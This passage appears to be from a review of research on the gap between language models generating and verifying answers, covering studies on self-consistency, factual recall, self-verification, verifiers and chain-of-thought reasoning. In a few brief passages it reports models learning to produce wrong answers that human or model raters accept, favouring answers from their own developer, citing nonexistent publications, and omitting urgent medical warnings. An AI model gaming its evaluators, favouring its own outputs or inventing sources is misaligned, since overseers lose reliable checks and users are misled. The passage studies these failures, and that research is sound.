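The model is equally good at choosing in both cases, but the difference is seven times as large when its answers vary. In the actual experiment, the team limited the randomness so that the model would give only high-probability answers, which probably made many of them alike. GPT-4-turbo also had little room to improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.6%.

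A more direct measure of selection would use only the questions for which the model wrote both right and wrong answers, and count how often it picks a right one. The difference score is a poor measure of how well the model can judge its answers, but it is still useful for deciding whether having the model review them is worthwhile.

As with XSUM, the results depended on how plausible the wrong answers were. Jiang and colleagues replaced the models' wrong answers on TriviaQA with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong answers on GSM8K by 100. Selection scores improved on both benchmarks, and on TriviaQA they far exceeded the generation scores. A model's own mistakes are difficult distractors because they were probable enough for the model to generate.

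The team also tested whether training a model to predict the next token makes it worse at selection. They used Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which learned by filling in missing parts of texts. Choosing raised Flan-T5-XXL's score by 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, and Flan-UL2's by 4.2 and 4.8. All four gains were statistically significant. This fits West and colleagues' explanation, but the models also learned from different data, so the training method may not be the reason for the gains.

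These findings matter for methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. When the team repeated earlier experiments with one such method, models preferred the revised version between 46.5% and 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. In one task, a model had to write a sentence using all the keywords on a list. Its revisions mostly added to the previous sentence, and the score rose even when the model did not follow its own feedback.

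### When a correct answer is rarely written

A model can also seem inconsistent because some correct answers are uncommon. Asked to name a noble gas, it might often write "helium" and almost never "oganesson", but it should accept both as correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that researchers must correct for how common each answer is before they compare what a model writes with what it accepts.

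They derive a correction by imagining a speaker who has consistent beliefs about which answers are correct. When asked for a correct answer, the speaker gives only answers that it believes to be correct. When asked for an incorrect one, it gives only answers that it believes to be wrong. Let V be the probability that the speaker assigns to answer y being correct. Then:

V / (1 − V) = [P(y | asked for a correct answer) / P(y | asked for an incorrect answer)] × r

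The term r is how readily the speaker would give y as an incorrect answer if it judged y wrong, divided by how readily it would give y as a correct answer if it judged y right. If y is a common word that the speaker would give equally readily in both cases, r is 1.

Suppose the speaker is 98% sure that helium and oganesson are noble gases, and thinks there is a 2% chance that chlorine is one. The numbers in this table are invented, with r equal to 1:

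| | Helium | Oganesson | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the answer is correct | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| How readily the speaker gives it | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Probability when asked for a correct answer | 0.392 | 0.00098 | 0.002 |
| Probability when asked for an incorrect answer | 0.008 | 0.00002 | 0.098 |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 49 | 49 | 0.02 |

The probability of each answer is the belief multiplied by how readily the speaker gives it. When asked for a correct answer, the speaker is about twice as likely to give chlorine, which is wrong, as oganesson, which is right. The ratio corrects for this because the readiness cancels out. The ratio is the same for helium and oganesson, and far lower for chlorine.

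The corrected score is the logarithm of this ratio:

corrected score = log P(y | asked for a correct answer) − log P(y | asked for an incorrect answer)

The researchers also tried subtracting the log-likelihood of the answer without a prompt, which is close to the PMI scoring that Holtzman and colleagues proposed. Both versions are approximations, because real models don't have fully consistent beliefs and nobody can measure r directly.

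The team tested the scores on three tasks. IFEval consists of instructions with conditions that can be checked, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. HumanEval consists of Python programming problems. The third task is to name members of a category, such as types of furniture. For each prompt, they had a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers and measured how often a score ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

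| Task | Raw log-likelihood | No-prompt correction | Incorrect-answer correction | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 57.5% | 81.0% | 64.5% | 78.4% |
| HumanEval | 65.7% | 72.9% | 71.1% | 90.8% |
| Category members | 66.9% | 77.7% | 81.2% | 94.9% |

The last column shows how well the model ranked the answers when asked whether each was correct. The HumanEval results are for Gemma 4 31B, and the others are for the older Gemma 2 9B.

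On IFEval, the no-prompt correction removed the whole gap between generation and verification. The raw score had been higher for short, generic emails that stayed close to the wording of the prompt but broke the instructions. On the other two tasks, the gap shrank, but even with the better correction, verification was still ahead by about 18 points on HumanEval and 14 on category members. On these tasks, the models could recognise correct answers that their generation probabilities did not favour, even after the correction for frequency.

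Neither correction worked best on every task. On HumanEval, the no-prompt correction improved the ranking but lowered the correlation between the generation and verification scores from 0.34 to 0.22. Picking the better correction for each task after seeing the results would make the corrected scores look somewhat better than they are.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Rodriguez and colleagues used the corrected score to train models, in a method called FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment). It takes two answers to the same prompt, one of which the model rates clearly higher when asked to verify them. Call the higher-rated answer y⁺ and the other y⁻, and let s be the corrected generation score. Training reduces the following quantity:

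loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when y⁺ has a much higher generation score than y⁻, and large when the order is reversed. Training therefore pushes the generation scores to rank answers in the same order as verification does. FLORA also includes ordinary training on labelled examples, so it doesn't depend only on the model's own verification.

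On HumanEval, the method raised the share of pairs that Gemma 4 31B's corrected score ranked properly from 72.9% to 94.2%. Ordinary training on labelled examples reached 84.5%, and the method without the frequency correction during training reached 87.9%. The model's accuracy at verification also rose, from 71.4% to 88.3%, so the better agreement did not come from making verification worse.

The advantage did not hold in every test. For Qwen3.5-9B on HumanEval, ordinary training reached 94.1%, while the better version of FLORA reached only 88.9%. For Gemma 2 9B on IFEval, the version with the no-prompt correction raised the score from 78.2% to 85.1%, but the version with the incorrect-answer correction lowered it to 60.8%.

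All these scores measure how well a model ranks existing answers, many of them written by other models. A model might learn to rank the rare answers better without changing the answer it would write itself. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown an improvement in a model's most likely answers.

### Agreement does not guarantee accuracy

Greater agreement between generation and verification helps only if the answers they agree on are correct, since a model that writes a wrong answer and then approves it is also consistent. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) examined whether models that agree with themselves more often also make fewer mistakes.

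Researchers had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, generate something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. In one of the 12 tests, a model gave an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid. In another, it rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, and then answered the new question. The tests covered 491 concepts from areas such as medicine and finance. The researchers rescaled each score so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

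Agreement between what models wrote and how they judged it varied widely. Models nearly always accepted their own examples of a concept, with an average score of 0.89. When they wrote a deliberately incomplete explanation and then judged whether it was incomplete, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked, but then said that not all of them applied.

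The researchers compared consistency with accuracy using a set of medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). Proniakin's team had language models play doctor and patient, and had other models look for mistakes in the conversations. In one example, the model playing the doctor suggests an antidepressant and reports no major interactions, although the patient takes ibuprofen and the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The team turned the mistakes into short written cases, and medical experts confirmed 211 of them.

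Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped these mistakes under 49 medical concepts and calculated how often each model repeated the mistakes related to each concept. They then fitted this equation:

expected share of mistakes repeated = σ(β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency)

Exam accuracy is the model's score on ordinary medical exam questions about the same concept. The regression includes it so that differences in medical knowledge don't distort the result. The coefficient β₂ measures how mistakes vary with self-consistency when exam accuracy is the same.

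Mancoridis and Hitzig estimated β₂ at 1.116, so an increase of 0.1 in a model's consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma, because self-consistency makes a model easier to use in automated work but was associated with more errors here.

The pattern holds only between models. When the researchers compared concepts within the same model, β₂ fell to 0.147 and was no longer statistically significant. A model was not noticeably more likely to make mistakes about the concepts it was most consistent on. The result therefore depends on differences among just nine models, because one of the ten was no longer available for the medical analysis. Those models differ in many other ways that could explain both their consistency and their mistakes.

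Not every model fits the pattern. In the evaluation by Proniakin and colleagues, Mistral Large handled 13% of the cases correctly and GPT-4o 15%, the two lowest scores. Yet GPT-4o scored well above average on several of the consistency tests, while Mistral Large scored well below average on several.

The choice of cases also affects the comparison. Proniakin and colleagues kept a case only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake, and if neither did, their program could write a harder version. The cases therefore reflect the weaknesses of those two models in particular. Even the best model, GPT-5.2, handled 53% of them correctly, but this is weak evidence of how often it would make a mistake with ordinary patients.

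Another possible explanation is that some models are more inclined to answer "yes". In many of the consistency tests, a model agrees with itself by answering "yes" to a question about its own output, so a model that nearly always said "yes" would appear very consistent. The correction for chance doesn't remove the effect of this tendency, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate it from real consistency.

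The test with incomplete explanations gives some reason to suspect it. Leaving out this one test reduced β₂ from 1.116 to 0.617, which was not significant once the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same model. They compare the test to medical advice that points in the right direction but omits an urgent warning. For example, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and wonders if it is anxiety, and the model mostly agrees without first telling the patient to get urgent help.

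But a model scores well on this test when it correctly identifies its explanation as incomplete. One would expect such a model to omit fewer warnings, but the models that scored well tended to make more of the medical mistakes. A general tendency to answer "yes" could explain this, especially if it also makes a model too likely to accept a patient's own explanation, but the study did not test this.

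## When is recognising an answer easier than producing it?

People can check a completed sudoku for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes much faster than they can solve it. If language models are like people in this respect, they should often recognise right answers that they can't produce, which is the opposite of what the Generative AI Paradox proposes. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model verifies answers than it generates them. A negative gap means that the model is better at generating.

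In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap, which may have different causes. Sudoku is an example of a computational gap. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly NP, and the class that a program can also solve quickly P. They generally believe that some NP problems are not in P.

A model may recognise a fact it can't produce, much as a person may fail to recall a name but recognise it on a list. Verifying a fact also takes less output, because the model only has to choose between "true" and "false", whereas an answer may need several tokens, any of which can be wrong. Aesthetic quality can also be easier to recognise than to produce. Readers can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write like him.

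Recognising an answer is no longer easier than producing it if the model must first write down what counts as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studies models that have to list all the acceptable answers to a question. They must recall every answer, so they can omit some without detecting it, even ones they would have accepted if shown them.

### Selection is easier than verification

Chandak and colleagues compare selecting an answer with verifying one by asking whether perfect ability at either task would be enough for the other. A perfect verifier can always select the right option by judging each one separately and picking the one that passes. But being able to select perfectly isn't always enough to verify, because a selector relies on one of the options being right. If the only options for the capital of Australia were Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, it would still have to pick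 one.

How hard it is to generate an answer, compared with verifying one, depends on the number of correct answers. If there is only one, a perfect generator can verify a candidate by writing the answer and comparing the two, but a perfect verifier can generate the answer only by trying texts until one passes, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

Generation gets easier as more answers become acceptable. If one in ten possible texts is correct, guessing at random and checking each guess takes ten tries on average. Generation can even become easier than verification. For example, a model can easily produce two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to tell whether two large networks have the same structure. This could also explain some of the results behind the Generative AI Paradox, since an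 article has many acceptable summaries, but a wrong summary may differ from an acceptable one by a single name.

Checking an answer can be easy even when there are many correct ones. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but the last digit is enough to recognise one.

Chandak and colleagues also compared the three abilities in Qwen models, using MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models did much better at selection than at verification or generation. Verification and generation scores were similar, around 60% for the largest models, and smaller models were worse at verification.

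But their verification score gave the model credit for a question only if it judged every option correctly, each one separately. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get credit for only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the questions. The results therefore don't show that judging a single answer is as hard as writing one.

### From misjudging statements to writing false ones

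Kalai and colleagues prove a relationship between how often a base model writes false statements and how badly it would do on a test of validity. Half of the texts in this test are valid ones from the training data. The other half are random choices from all the plausible errors. The model doesn't answer in words. It accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1 / |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of possible valid texts, then:

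rate of errors in generation ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgements − |V| / |E| − δ

The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the probability of those texts in the training data.

The bound follows from the two ways of failing the test:

1. The model accepts an error. Each such error has a probability above 1 / |E|, so if the model accepts a tenth of all errors, it must write them more than a tenth of the time.
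2. The model rejects a valid text. If rejected texts make up a tenth of the training data, the model must also give them a total probability of about a tenth, to within δ. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1 / |E|, so together they can account for no more than |V| / |E|. The rest must go to errors.

Half of the test texts are errors and half are valid, so the sum of the two failure rates is twice the overall rate of misjudgements.

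A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates as possible answers and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges whether such answers are valid 10% of the time, it must give a wrong date at least 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19%, of the time.

The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, and one would expect even more false statements with real data. The proof also requires δ to be small, which ordinary pretraining encourages. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability overall, it could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. Later training can increase δ. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated.

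The factor of two only rescales the validity test's error rate, which is 50% for guessing, to run from 0 to 1. It doesn't mean that generation is twice as hard. The test also uses random errors, which may be easier to detect than the mistakes a model would make. And the bound concerns the model's probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will answer correctly when asked whether a statement is true.

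A second version covers questions with exactly one right answer among C options, where "I don't know" isn't allowed:

rate of errors in generation ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible rate of misjudgements

The last term is the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve with any cut-off. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with old language models that predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". It must misjudge half of the combinations of opening and ending, so with two options it will also choose the wrong ending at least half the time.

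### Models learn to verify facts first

Researchers usually can't tell how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts (for example, that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained two models from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on these sentences, a small one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and a larger one with 11 to 14 billion.

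During training, the team repeatedly asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. The training text contained no such questions. To reduce the effect of any tendency of the models to agree, the team asked both whether each proposed cure was correct and whether it was incorrect.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At one stage, verification accuracy could be well above chance while generation accuracy was still close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in the small Phi-4 model. The usual measure of progress, how well a model predicts the training text, improved steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

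Some of the verification questions were easy, such as those with the false claim that the invented drug cured a real disease like malaria. To do well, a model mainly had to learn that two unfamiliar names belonged together, which is less than it needs to write one name when given the other.

The team then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to generate the invented facts, but their verification scores fell more slowly and levelled off higher. Larger models and models trained longer on the invented facts retained more.

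In the last experiment, the training sentences gave a new answer to each question. The models then generated the new answer instead of the old one, but accepted both when asked to verify them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never said that the old answer was wrong, just as news of a new champion rarely mentions that the previous one no longer holds the title. Accepting both answers may be reasonable for some of the facts, because a disease, for example, can have two cures.

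### Does the gap exist for real facts?

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about events from 2002 to 2024. The questions were about closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which people write about a great deal, scores of NBA basketball games, which get less coverage, and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. For events with little coverage, the models could neither generate nor verify the answers. With more coverage, verification improved before generation, and for the best-covered events the models did both accurately.

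For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about one of these games, Alice is right, and they ask the model to judge both scores. If the two verdicts are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| Accepted score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
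| Only Alice's | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The verdicts probably aren't independent, because a model that remembers the game is likely to get both right. Without assuming independence, the same accuracies mean that the verdicts could support only Alice 68% to 80% of the time and only Bob 0% to 12% of the time. In either case, verification supports Alice more often than asking for the score directly, which supports her half the time. When the direct answer is wrong, it will usually be a third score that supports neither of them.

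Some of this advantage comes from guessing. A model that knows half the scores and guesses when asked to verify the rest would be right 75% of the time. GPT 5.4 averaged 84% across true and false scores, so it did recognise some scores that it couldn't produce, but fewer than the difference between 50% and 84% suggests.

Davidson and colleagues define a correction for guessing but leave it out of the overall gaps they report. The table shows the averages for all three subjects. The last column shows the verification score a model would get if it could verify exactly the facts it can generate and guessed on the rest.

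| Model | Generation | Verification | Expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Guessing alone explains the average gap almost exactly for five of the six models. The sixth, GPT 5.4 nano, did worse than chance at verifying answers. The gap for real facts therefore seems limited to cases like the 2013 games, where a model has learned something about an event but not enough to produce the answer.

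Refusals also affect the comparison. GPT 5.4 nano refused most direct questions about the less covered events, which counted against its generation score, but no model refused to verify an answer.

Some of the false answers were so far from the truth that a vague memory would be enough to reject them. For example, the researchers changed NBA scores by up to ten points, which could make the wrong team the winner.

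The team also looked for the multi-verse state in questions about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. Gemini 3 Flash confused the correct song with songs from later weeks about as often as with songs from earlier weeks, which looks more like uncertainty about dates than a failure to discard outdated facts. GPT 5.4 confused it more often with songs from earlier weeks than with songs from later ones, which better fits the results of the experiment with invented facts.

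### When checking its own answers helps a model

A model can verify other people's claims well and still gain little from checking its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured that gain directly. They had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families answer each question 128 times and then score every answer. Keeping only the answers that the model scored highly, they calculated:

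gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

This resembles the difference score that Jiang and colleagues used when models chose among four of their own answers. To account for models with little room to improve, Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain.

On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking, even though they could solve some of the problems. The relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model under some ways of scoring the answers, but the ordinary gap showed no such trend.

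Verification barely helped on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly and gained less than one point from verification. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking provides no new information.

Davidson and colleagues propose that the models had already seen these facts often enough for the gap to close. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest model still got more than half the questions wrong. The two studies also measured different things, because Davidson's team gave the model the right answer to judge, while in Song's experiment the model had to write it first. A model that never writes the right answer can't benefit from filtering its answers, even if it would recognise the right one.

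On 4-by-4 sudoku, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the solutions it kept after checking them were right. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing from checking. A problem that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data contained many examples of people checking arithmetic but few of people checking sudoku.

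*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that having one model check another's answers helped more when the verifier was stronger and less when the generator was stronger. Strong generators' mistakes were also harder to detect. As models improve, they become better at checking, but the mistakes they have to catch also become subtler.

Song and colleagues tried to build on the gains by training models on the answers they had kept and then repeating the process. The gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, and the models' answers became less varied, possibly because verification had removed correct but rare answers.

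### Harder questions and stronger models

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions with no known answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They wanted models to rule out bad answers before experts looked at them. To find out how well this would work, they first tested the models on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts.

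As the sudoku example suggests, the models were better at verifying answers than at producing them, and the gap widened as models became more capable. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly about 65% of the time.

However, accuracy is misleading here because most of the answers were wrong. The team's detailed results for different ways of checking imply that only about 13% of the 500 answers tested were right, so rejecting every answer would have been about 87% accurate.

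| Method | Accuracy | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple question | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple question | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, three stages of checks | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |
| Reject everything | 87% | none accepted | 0% |

Claude accepted nearly every answer, so its verdicts were almost useless. Asked the same simple question, o3 accepted 78.5% of the right answers and about 45% of the wrong ones, as calculated from these figures. That is clearly better than chance, so the gap widened with capability, but by much less than comparing 20% with 65% suggests. With the strictest method, an accepted answer was three times as likely to be right as a random one, but three quarters of the right answers were rejected.

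Being better at answering didn't always make a model better at judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 was the better judge when both only had to say whether an answer was right. With simple checks, the models tended to overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. The three-stage checks with o3 removed most of this bias.

On the unsolved questions, 144 answers passed the checks. Experts had reviewed 91 of them when the paper came out and found only ten correct. Many of the others cited publications that don't exist.

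### Producing the right answer is not enough

A model that is rarely right may still produce a correct answer if it tries many times. If each attempt has a probability p of being correct and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 65% after ten attempts and 99.5% after fifty. But picking one of the fifty answers at random still gives a correct answer only 10% of the time. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states that more attempts make a useful answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise.

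*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates how far an imperfect verifier can help. Let τ be the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the system picks one of the accepted answers at random, its accuracy after many attempts approaches:

accuracy = pτ / [pτ + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a verifier is as accurate as GPT 5.4 was on the 2013 basketball scores, with τ = 0.80 and f = 0.12. If p is again 0.1, the accuracy levels off at 43%, however many attempts the model makes. When right answers are this rare, accepting fewer wrong ones matters a great deal. Reducing f to 0.01 would raise the limit to 90%.

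Asking the verifier again may not help much, because a verifier that accepts a wrong answer once is likely to accept it again. Other verifiers may make the same mistake. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false stock index values 3.3 times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

Another way to choose is to take the most common answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that this also stops helping when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, because extra attempts only make that answer more likely to be chosen. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) similarly found that when few of a model's attempts at a problem were correct, a verifier often ranked a wrong one first. Even when the system selected the right number, the reasoning behind it was seldom sound.

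### Three ways to miss a correct program

Programs are easier to check than most texts because a computer can run them. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026), a model wrote many programs for each task and then its own tests for choosing among them. The team used separate tests to determine which programs were really correct, so they could identify three reasons for a failure:

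- **No correct candidate.** None of the programs solves the task.
- **Tests that can't tell the programs apart.** A correct program and an incorrect one pass and fail exactly the same tests.
- **Poor use of the tests.** The results do distinguish the programs, but the selection rule picks a wrong one.

The team separated the last two by calculating how often a perfect selector would succeed if it could see only the test results. They measured all three on four programming benchmarks, with 500 attempts at each task. Poor use of the tests lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points. Tests that couldn't distinguish the programs lowered it by 5.4 to 18.6 points, and were the main problem on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among the 500 attempts, so even perfect selection would have failed on them.

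The next table shows how much selection helped a compressed version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with 50 attempts. The last column gives results when the system used tests supplied with the benchmark instead of the model's own.

| Benchmark | One attempt | 50 attempts, model's tests | 50 attempts, supplied tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
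| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

The model's own tests helped on every benchmark, so it could recognise some correct programs that it would not have written reliably in one attempt. On BigCodeBench, the supplied tests improved accuracy three times as much as the model's own tests did. This comparison somewhat favours the supplied tests, because Galanti and colleagues took them from the same original benchmark set as the final tests.

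### Checkers that don't rely on the model's judgement

A faulty program can still pass a finite set of tests. Proof checkers such as Lean offer a stronger guarantee because they verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a model writes a thousand proofs and one passes, the model doesn't have to recognise which one is right. A few lines of code can likewise check the Sudoku solutions that the smaller Qwen models could not judge.

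*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a verifier of this kind. It must accept only what is true, take much less effort than producing an answer, and remain reliable when a model is trained to get past it. The paper argues that such verifiers exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Human raters and language models fail the last condition, because a model can learn to produce wrong answers that they accept.

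Even a proof checker establishes only that a conclusion follows from its formal assumptions. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

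## Does reasoning before answering help models choose correctly?

A model without a proof checker can still work through a question in writing before it answers. Reasoning models do this by default, and many instruction-tuned models do it when prompted. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought.

Writing out steps helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, it must do any arithmetic or comparison internally. If it first writes "3x = 9", that result is in the text for the model to use when it computes the next token.

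### The answer depends on the working

Call the question and its options x, an answer a, and a piece of written working r. When an evaluator reads the probabilities straight after the question, the score of an answer is P(a | x). A model that reasons first gives its answer after both the question and the working, and it could write many different workings. Its overall chance of giving answer a is:

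chance of a = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r), summed over every working r

In this invented example, the right answer to a mathematics question is B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.30 straight after the question. When it reasons first, its working is correct 85% of the time. It gives B a probability of 0.99 after correct working and 0.01 after faulty working, so its overall chance of answering B is 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.01, or about 84%.

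The 0.30 correctly describes what the model can do without working, but it is a poor guide to how well the model will do when it reasons. The 0.99 is also misleading, because by then the model is mostly copying a conclusion it has already written. After faulty working that ends in C, it could give C an equally high probability. There are too many possible workings to list, so the practical way to estimate the 84% is to have the model answer many times and count how often it is correct.

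Written reasoning makes little difference on some questions. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks without it. The same analysis estimates that the model can do tasks that would take people 7.2 hours without written reasoning, but the interval around that estimate runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit, so it is of little use.

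### Following the grammar when the events are odd

"The cat that the dog chased meowed" is easy to understand partly because dogs do chase cats. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same grammar, but a reader who relies on what usually happens might think the mailman delivered the mail. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) used sentences like these to test whether models follow the grammar or rely on plausibility.

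They collected 360 sentences, half of them plausible, at six levels of complexity. A level 2 sentence is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". To understand it, a reader has to match the nouns to the verbs in reverse order: the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. A level 6 sentence has seven nouns followed by seven verbs. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, and a program made the implausible ones by giving each noun a verb that suited a different noun.

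The models answered six questions about each noun. The two easy ones were about who did what to whom. The medium ones required counting the people or things in the sentence and working out what an indirect description, such as "the entity that was startled", referred to. The hard ones were about which events led to an action and what resulted from it. The models wrote short answers without seeing any options, so the study measures how well they understood the sentences rather than how well they choose among given answers.

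Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the test with their reasoning mode off and on. For DeepSeek, the team compared two models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, which also differ in their training. These are the results at level 6:

| Model and questions | Plausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, easy | 80.9% | 94.6% | 43.0% | 91.9% |
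| Gemini, easy | 54.6% | 79.1% | 32.7% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek, easy | 45.6% | 89.5% | 20.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude, hard | 18.0% | 58.8% | 15.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini, hard | 7.2% | 32.7% | 6.2% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek, hard | 18.8% | 51.4% | 16.8% | 34.3% |

Reasoning raised every score in the table. The clearest change was in Claude's answers to the easy questions. Without reasoning, it scored 38 points lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, but with reasoning the difference was less than 3 points. Apparently, Claude had been guessing who did what based on which events were likely, and largely stopped once it could work through the grammar.

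On the hard questions, Claude gained about 41 points from reasoning on plausible sentences and 45 on implausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences. For DeepSeek, the gap between the two kinds of sentence grew from 2 points to 17. Without reasoning, it got fewer than one in five hard questions right for either kind, so there was little room for a gap. The increase therefore doesn't mean that reasoning made DeepSeek rely more on plausibility. On the easy questions, where there was more room for a gap, reasoning narrowed it for all three pairs.

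Plausibility could still mislead a model while it reasoned. In one sentence about seven vehicles, a bicycle orbits an ambulance. Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", which is what the ambulance did, and wrote in its reasoning that this made sense. In another sentence, the grammar makes a teacher the one who reads a mailman his rights. Gemini gave no answer because it found nobody in the sentence who did this. Claude reached the right answer in 601 tokens and DeepSeek in 3,498.

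Reasoning also lowered some scores on the simplest sentences. At level 1, Claude's accuracy on medium questions about implausible sentences fell from 95.0% to 82.5%, and Gemini's fell from 100% to 80.0%. Madhusudan and colleagues blame overthinking. Their example is a sentence about a lawyer who "prepared his case", a judge who questioned him, and a mayor who appointed the judge. The official number of entities is three, but the reasoning models also counted the case and answered four.

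Four is a reasonable answer, so the question may be flawed. The implausible sentences contain many verb phrases like "delivered mail" and "took food orders from", which add nouns that a careful reader might count. Long verb phrases also make a sentence harder to follow, whether or not it is plausible. Some of the difference between the two kinds of sentence may therefore be unrelated to plausibility.

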